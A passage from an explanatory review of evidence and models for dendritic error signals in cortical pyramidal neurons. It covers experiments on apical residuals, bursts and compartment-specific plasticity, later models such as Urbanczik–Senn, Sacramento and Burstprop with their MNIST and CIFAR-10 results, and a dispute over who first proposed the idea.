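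The direction of the effect is also hard to reconcile with Körding and König's version. P− dendrites were relatively amplified while the pattern moved away from the target, which is when P− activity does the most damage. If strong apical input promotes strengthening, as in the two-site model, this should have reinforced the wrong behaviour, yet P− neurons became quieter over the two weeks. Perhaps the learning rule differs from the one in the model, or perhaps the residuals partly reflect which group of neurons was active at the time. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because neurons that had no influence on the screen, but whose activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons, showed the same pattern as that group.

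The team also tested whether the dendritic signals were necessary. In a second set of mice, they used light to activate inhibitory neurons in layer 1 that act on apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− residuals disappeared, and the animals did not learn. They succeeded on 51% of trials early in training and 56% late, neither significantly better than chance. But the treatment also cut the rate of somatic calcium events by almost 80%. The researchers partly compensated by recalibrating the task to the lower activity, but losing so much activity might still have prevented learning for reasons unrelated to teaching signals.

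Nobody measured synaptic strength in this experiment, so it is unknown whether the residuals change synapses or take part in moment-to-moment processing. Their origin is also unknown. Francioni and colleagues mention higher cortical areas, neuromodulators and local circuits as possible sources. They also note that the data could fit target propagation, in which a neuron receives a desired activity level instead of an error.

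A negative result would also have been hard to interpret. Von Hünerbein and colleagues distinguish models in which a compartment represents the error explicitly, so that a suitable probe could measure it, from models in which each synapse computes the error from other signals in the cell. In the second kind, errors can guide learning even though no recording from a dendrite would show them.

### Corrections, bursts and surprise

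Apical activity in the frontal cortex also seems related to mistakes. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained mice to lick a left or right spout after a tone, and then moved both spouts to the right. Mice aiming for the right spout now often hit the left one. After 54% of these errors they tried again in the correct direction, and after the rest they gave up or licked the wrong way. The tuft dendrites of layer 5 neurons were especially active when the mice corrected themselves and much less active when they did not. A plain error signal should have appeared in both cases, because the first lick and its result were the same.

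The dendritic activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick made contact, too late to have caused the correction but consistent with a role in learning. However, Scheib and colleagues recorded dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days and could not match dendrites to their cell bodies. They did not test causality or know independently what each neuron contributed to the movement.

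In Körding and König's model, strong apical input makes the neuron burst, so recordings of bursts are another source of evidence. In rats trained to lick when they felt a weak electrical stimulus in the somatosensory cortex, bursts made up a larger share of neurons' firing after trials on which the animal failed to respond. The difference appeared about 400 milliseconds after the time for a response had run out, and before any difference in the overall firing rate. This looks like an error signal reaching a primary sensory area. But it came roughly 1.6 seconds after the stimulus, so the synapses involved would need to retain some trace of their earlier activity for more than a second. The electrodes recorded spikes from outside the cells, so the role of the apical dendrites is unknown. In the visual cortex of awake mice, bursting occurs very soon after a stimulus and is strongest for stimuli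 that drive the cells from the bottom up, so a burst is not a reliable sign of top-down input.

Some researchers doubt that apical dendrites signal signed errors at all. *Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons* (2025) treats the signal as unsigned and argues that theories of apical error coding have had little biological support. An unsigned error indicates that something unexpected happened but not whether a given neuron should fire more or less. Such a signal could switch learning on, much as the calcium spike does in the invariance networks, but it could not replace the 1.0 and −1.0 in the chain above.

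### Do the two sets of synapses learn differently?

William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as the animals learned a movement. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) reproduces the abstract of their *Science* paper. Synapses on the basal dendrites of layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as the neuron's spikes, while those on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours. When the researchers blocked the neuron's spikes, basal strengthening diminished and apical plasticity was unaffected.

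Komiyama told UC San Diego, in *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, that the finding "fundamentally changes" how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The finding supports treating the dendrites as separate sites with some independence from each other, but it conflicts with a detail of the invariance model, in which apical and basal synapses follow the same rule. The experiment did not identify an error signal, and the abstract does not report whether apical input influences what basal synapses learn. Testing this influence would require varying the apical input while holding the neuron's spiking constant, then measuring the change at the basal synapses.

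## What did later dendritic models of deep learning take from this work, and what did they add?

Later models kept Körding and König's separation between a neuron's ordinary input and its teaching signal, but almost entirely changed the source of that signal. The two-site neuron of 2001 could store an error but had no realistic way to obtain one. From 2014, several groups proposed ways for a neuron to compute an error, including its sign, from inputs it could plausibly receive.

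### A dendrite that predicts the cell body

In 2014, Urbanczik and Senn, in *Learning by the Dendritic Prediction of Somatic Spiking*, described a neuron with a soma and one dendrite, and no separate apical compartment. The synapses that learn are on the dendrite. The teaching signal arrives through other synapses at the soma, where it pulls the voltage towards a target. The dendrite's voltage acts as a prediction of how fast the soma will fire, and learning reduces the difference between the two. In simplified form, the rule is

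Δw ∝ [φ(U) − φ(V)] r

where U is the voltage of the soma, V is the voltage the dendrite alone would produce there, φ converts a voltage into a firing rate, and r is the activity of the sending neuron. Suppose the dendrite alone would make the cell fire 10 times a second. If the teaching input raises this to 14, the error is +4 and the active dendritic synapses strengthen. If it lowers the rate to 7, the error is −3 and they weaken. Once the dendrite produces the target rate by itself, the teaching input has no further effect and can stop.

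This gives the error a sign, which a calcium spike cannot do. It also suggests that a synapse could detect the error by comparing spikes travelling back from the soma, which reflect the actual firing, with the local voltage, which reflects the prediction. Urbanczik and Senn used the rule to store four patterns of activity in a network of 500 neurons, which could reproduce a pattern after a brief prompt. When neighbouring neurons supplied the teaching input instead of an outside teacher, a sheet of 1,600 neurons organised itself so that similar stimuli activated the same region. One kind of neuron could therefore learn with or without a teacher, as in Körding and König's work.

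The model does not explain where a hidden neuron in a deep network would get its target, since every neuron that learns from a teacher needs its own teaching input. The teaching signal also changes what the neuron transmits during training, and Körding and König wanted a second site to prevent this mixing of teaching and transmission.

### Feedback with and without the answer

Guerguiev and colleagues modeled learning in hidden neurons in 2017. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their basic network had 784 input neurons (one per pixel), 500 hidden neurons and ten output neurons (one per digit), all of which communicated by spikes. The output neurons sent feedback to the apical compartments of the hidden neurons.

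The program presents each image in two phases. In the first, the network responds without help. The program then averages each hidden neuron's apical voltage over the last 20 to 30 milliseconds and converts the average into a plateau potential, the model's version of a calcium spike. In the second phase, a teaching current drives the correct output neuron to its maximum rate and silences the others. This changes the feedback, and the program calculates a second plateau potential. The hidden neuron's error is the second plateau potential minus the first. If the potential rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the error is +0.2 and the neuron should become more active. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the error is −0.1.

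The difference between the plateaus can be negative even though neither plateau is. The output neurons send back only their ordinary activity, so they need no extra channel for errors. Weight transport is unnecessary too, because the feedback weights are random and stay fixed while the forward weights adapt to them. Lillicrap and colleagues had discovered this effect, known as feedback alignment, in 2016. At the start of training, the changes to the hidden neurons' synapses were at right angles to those that backpropagation would make, and so unrelated to them. The angle later fell to about 65 degrees and then rose to about 70. When the feedback carried firing rates instead of spikes, the angle fell to about 35 degrees, so spike noise caused much of the inaccuracy.

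After 60 passes through 60,000 training images, a network with no hidden layer misclassified 8.3% of the test images. One hidden layer reduced this to 4.1% and two reduced it to 3.2%, but further layers brought no significant improvement. In the network with two hidden layers, the output neurons projected directly to both, so the experiment did not test whether one hidden layer could pass an error to another.

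In these simulations the apical voltage had no effect on the soma. Guerguiev and colleagues then added a connection from the apical dendrite to the soma. When this connection was one-twelfth as strong as the basal one, the network learned about as well as before, but when the two were equally strong, it learned much worse. Körding and König had found a similar limit on how strongly a neuron's own activity could affect its apical potential.

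The journal's reviewers criticized the use of two phases in Guerguiev and colleagues' model. They pointed out that a synapse would have to store one signal, wait some tens of milliseconds, store another and subtract them. The difference arises in the apical dendrite, but the synapses it must change are on the basal dendrites. Some global signal would also have to indicate which phase the network was in. In the published paper, Guerguiev and colleagues acknowledged these problems and offered speculative solutions. For instance, bursts could carry the size of the plateau to the basal dendrites, and brain rhythms or chemical modulators could mark the phases. They also derived the testable prediction that basal synapses should strengthen when apical input arrives later than basal input, and weaken when apical input stops first.

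### Subtracting the expected feedback

In *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018), Sacramento, Costa and colleagues found a way to make the comparison at a single moment. In their model, the apical compartment receives excitation from the layer above and inhibition from nearby interneurons. The interneurons learn to predict and cancel the feedback that the layer's own activity will cause. Suppose the layer above normally returns 5 units of excitation and the interneurons subtract 5, so the apical dendrite is silent. If a teaching signal changes the activity above so that the excitation rises to 6 or falls to 4, an error of +1 or −1 remains.

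This error leaks into the soma and slightly changes the neuron's firing rate. The basal synapses then adjust, following a version of Urbanczik and Senn's rule, until basal input alone would produce the new rate. The leak thus carries the error from the apical dendrite to the basal synapses, one of the steps that had worried the reviewers in 2017. The neuron's axon also sends activity and error together to the layer below, where the circuit separates out the error as the part of the feedback that the interneurons did not predict.

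The drawback is that the teaching signal again affects the neuron's output. Sacramento and colleagues showed mathematically that the weight changes approach those of backpropagation as this effect becomes very weak, if the feedback weights match the forward ones. In most of their simulations, they used fixed random feedback instead.

A network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons misclassified 1.96% of the MNIST test images, compared with 1.53% for a conventional network trained by backpropagation. When Sacramento and colleagues froze the connections between the two hidden layers, the error rose only to 2.11%, which suggests that useful errors were reaching the first hidden layer. To make the digit experiment manageable, however, they began training with interneurons that already cancelled the feedback, and they updated the voltages in two steps per image instead of simulating them continuously.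 The continuous version learned a smaller task, in which a network with 50 hidden neurons imitated the output of another network. The evidence for learning without phases is therefore weaker than the digit score alone would suggest.

### Errors sent as bursts

Payeur and colleagues (2021) found another way to send two signals down one axon in their model, Burstprop. As von Hünerbein and colleagues describe it, a neuron produces events, each either a single spike or a burst. Basal input determines how often events occur, and apical input determines how likely an event is to be a burst. Synapses on the next layer's cell bodies weaken briefly with rapid use, so a burst has about the same effect as a single spike and the synapses transmit only the rate of events. Synapses on the apical dendrites of the layer below strengthen briefly with rapid use, so they respond almost entirely to bursts.

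The learning rule compares the number of bursts with the number expected:

Δw ∝ (B − P S) E

Here B is the number of bursts, S the number of events, P the usual probability that an event is a burst, and E a running average of the sending neuron's activity. If a neuron produces 20 events and P is 0.2, the expected number of bursts is 4. Its active synapses strengthen if it produces 6 bursts and weaken if it produces 2.

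Of the later models, Burstprop is the closest to Körding and König's, in which apical input triggers bursts and bursts trigger learning. It adds a role for single spikes, which weaken synapses, so that the proportion of bursts can represent a signed error. It also depends on the effect of bursts on other neurons, which the 2001 simulations left out.

The weakness of Payeur and colleagues' model is that neurons burst at a baseline rate even when there is no error, and these bursts would act as an error signal in the layer below. The network therefore needs a period without teaching to measure the baseline. The full spiking version learned only small problems, such as responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. For image classification, they replaced individual spikes with average rates.

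In *Single-phase deep learning in cortico-cortical networks*, Greedy, Pemberton and colleagues (2022) removed the separate phase by applying Sacramento and colleagues' idea of cancellation to bursts. They added a second set of feedback connections that respond to events whether or not these are bursts. These connections learn to cancel the effect of baseline bursting, so only a departure from the baseline changes the apical voltage. In a test with two inputs and eight-second stimuli, both burst models learned when the teaching signal was absent for the first 7.2 seconds of each stimulus, but only the new model learned when the signal was present throughout.

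Greedy and colleagues also compared the models on MNIST, using five-layer networks with random feedback. Their 2022 model misclassified 1.84% of the images and Burstprop 1.75%, but Sacramento and colleagues' 2018 model misclassified 10.65%, and its error rose as they added layers. The gap was smaller when they tested an idealised version of the 2018 model. Rui Ponte Costa worked on both the 2018 and 2022 models, so unfamiliarity with the older one probably doesn't explain its poor result.

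A harder test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The networks had three convolutional layers, which apply the same feature detectors across the whole image.

| Test error on CIFAR-10 | Random feedback weights | Matched feedback weights |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 36.30% | 22.62% |
| Burstprop | 41.32% | 24.15% |
| Greedy and colleagues | 38.99% | 22.92% |

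With matched weights, the newer burst model did almost as well as the conventional network. Random feedback raised the error of all three by 14 to 17 percentage points. It is a poor solution to the weight transport problem for images more demanding than handwritten digits, on which it had seemed adequate.

Several groups have since looked for ways feedback weights could learn to match the forward ones. In an early attempt, Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019) proposed a method for inferring the strength of forward connections from how neurons respond under a particular pattern of stimulation. More recent methods, from Max and colleagues (2024) and Gierlich and colleagues (2026), use the natural noise in neurons' activity to estimate the weights.

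### The models in 2026

The August 2026 review by von Hünerbein and colleagues describes two recent refinements. Stuck and colleagues (2025) gave the burst model two kinds of burst, a long one for positive errors and a short one for negative errors. When there is no error, the neuron does not burst, so there is no baseline to subtract. This made learning more stable and let the model learn more complex classification tasks. But Stuck and colleagues acknowledge that there is little experimental evidence for signed bursts, which may be more useful in brain-inspired computer chips than as an account of the cortex.

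Galloni and colleagues (2026) named their model after target propagation, which works with desired activities. But according to von Hünerbein and colleagues, the model reconstructs errors in the same way as Sacramento and colleagues' network, and the two models' weight changes are algebraically identical. The main additions in Galloni and colleagues' model make the circuit more realistic. Each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory, neurons in the same layer inhibit one another, and synapses keep a temporary trace of recent activity.

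Models that build errors through local inhibition need interneurons that closely match the expected feedback, and input that changes slowly enough for the network to settle. Von Hünerbein and colleagues also cite Max and colleagues (2026), who doubt that such errors can remain useful across more than two cortical areas. Greedy and colleagues' results with deeper networks are consistent with this doubt.

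Max and colleagues prefer to represent errors in separate neurons. In their circuit, pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 pass errors from area to area and deliver them to the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells, which represent the stimulus. Guerguiev and colleagues had argued against separate error neurons, but this circuit does not need one-to-one pairing because it tolerates loose matching between populations of different sizes. The apical dendrite still holds the error near the activity it refers to, but no longer has to compute the error. Max and three colleagues from the 2026 paper also co-wrote the review, so its comparison of the two designs is not neutral.

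### Who proposed the idea?

von Hünerbein and colleagues state that the use of separate dendritic compartments for deep credit assignment was "first proposed" by Guerguiev and colleagues in 2017. Their reference list includes neither Körding and König nor Spratling. But the 2017 paper does not support this account. Guerguiev and colleagues cite Körding and König's 2001 paper and Spratling's 2002 review for the observation that the anatomy of pyramidal neurons could keep feedforward and feedback signals apart for credit assignment. They describe their own work as having "expanded on an idea that previous authors have explored".

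Sacramento and colleagues more specifically credit Körding and König with the suggestion that a distinct apical site could simplify backpropagation, and they write that their circuit "builds upon this view". Walter Senn co-wrote both that paper and the 2026 review, so at least one of the reviewers knew of the earlier work. Judging by these texts, the proposal came from Körding and König. Guerguiev and colleagues added a spiking network that applied it to a standard image task without weight transport.

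The later models took their methods for calculating the error from other work. Guerguiev and colleagues combined random feedback with a way of setting targets that Lee and colleagues had published in 2015. Sacramento and colleagues took their learning rule from Urbanczik and Senn, and the burst models rely on a code that Naud and Sprekeler described in 2018. The physiological similarities between the later models and the 2001 papers probably come from a shared source, since Guerguiev and colleagues also based their plateau potentials on the recordings by Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann. Greedy and colleagues do not cite Körding and König, and any influence reached them through the models they built on.

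Spratling's 2002 review described the same anatomical separation and argued that feedback could guide both learning and perception. Guerguiev and colleagues cite the review alongside the 2001 paper, so they could have found the general idea in either.

In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording made the broader claim that the brain, like an artificial network, learns by optimising cost functions. Guerguiev and colleagues cite that review for the general idea that the brain may use something like deep learning, and cite the 2001 paper when they discuss dendrites.
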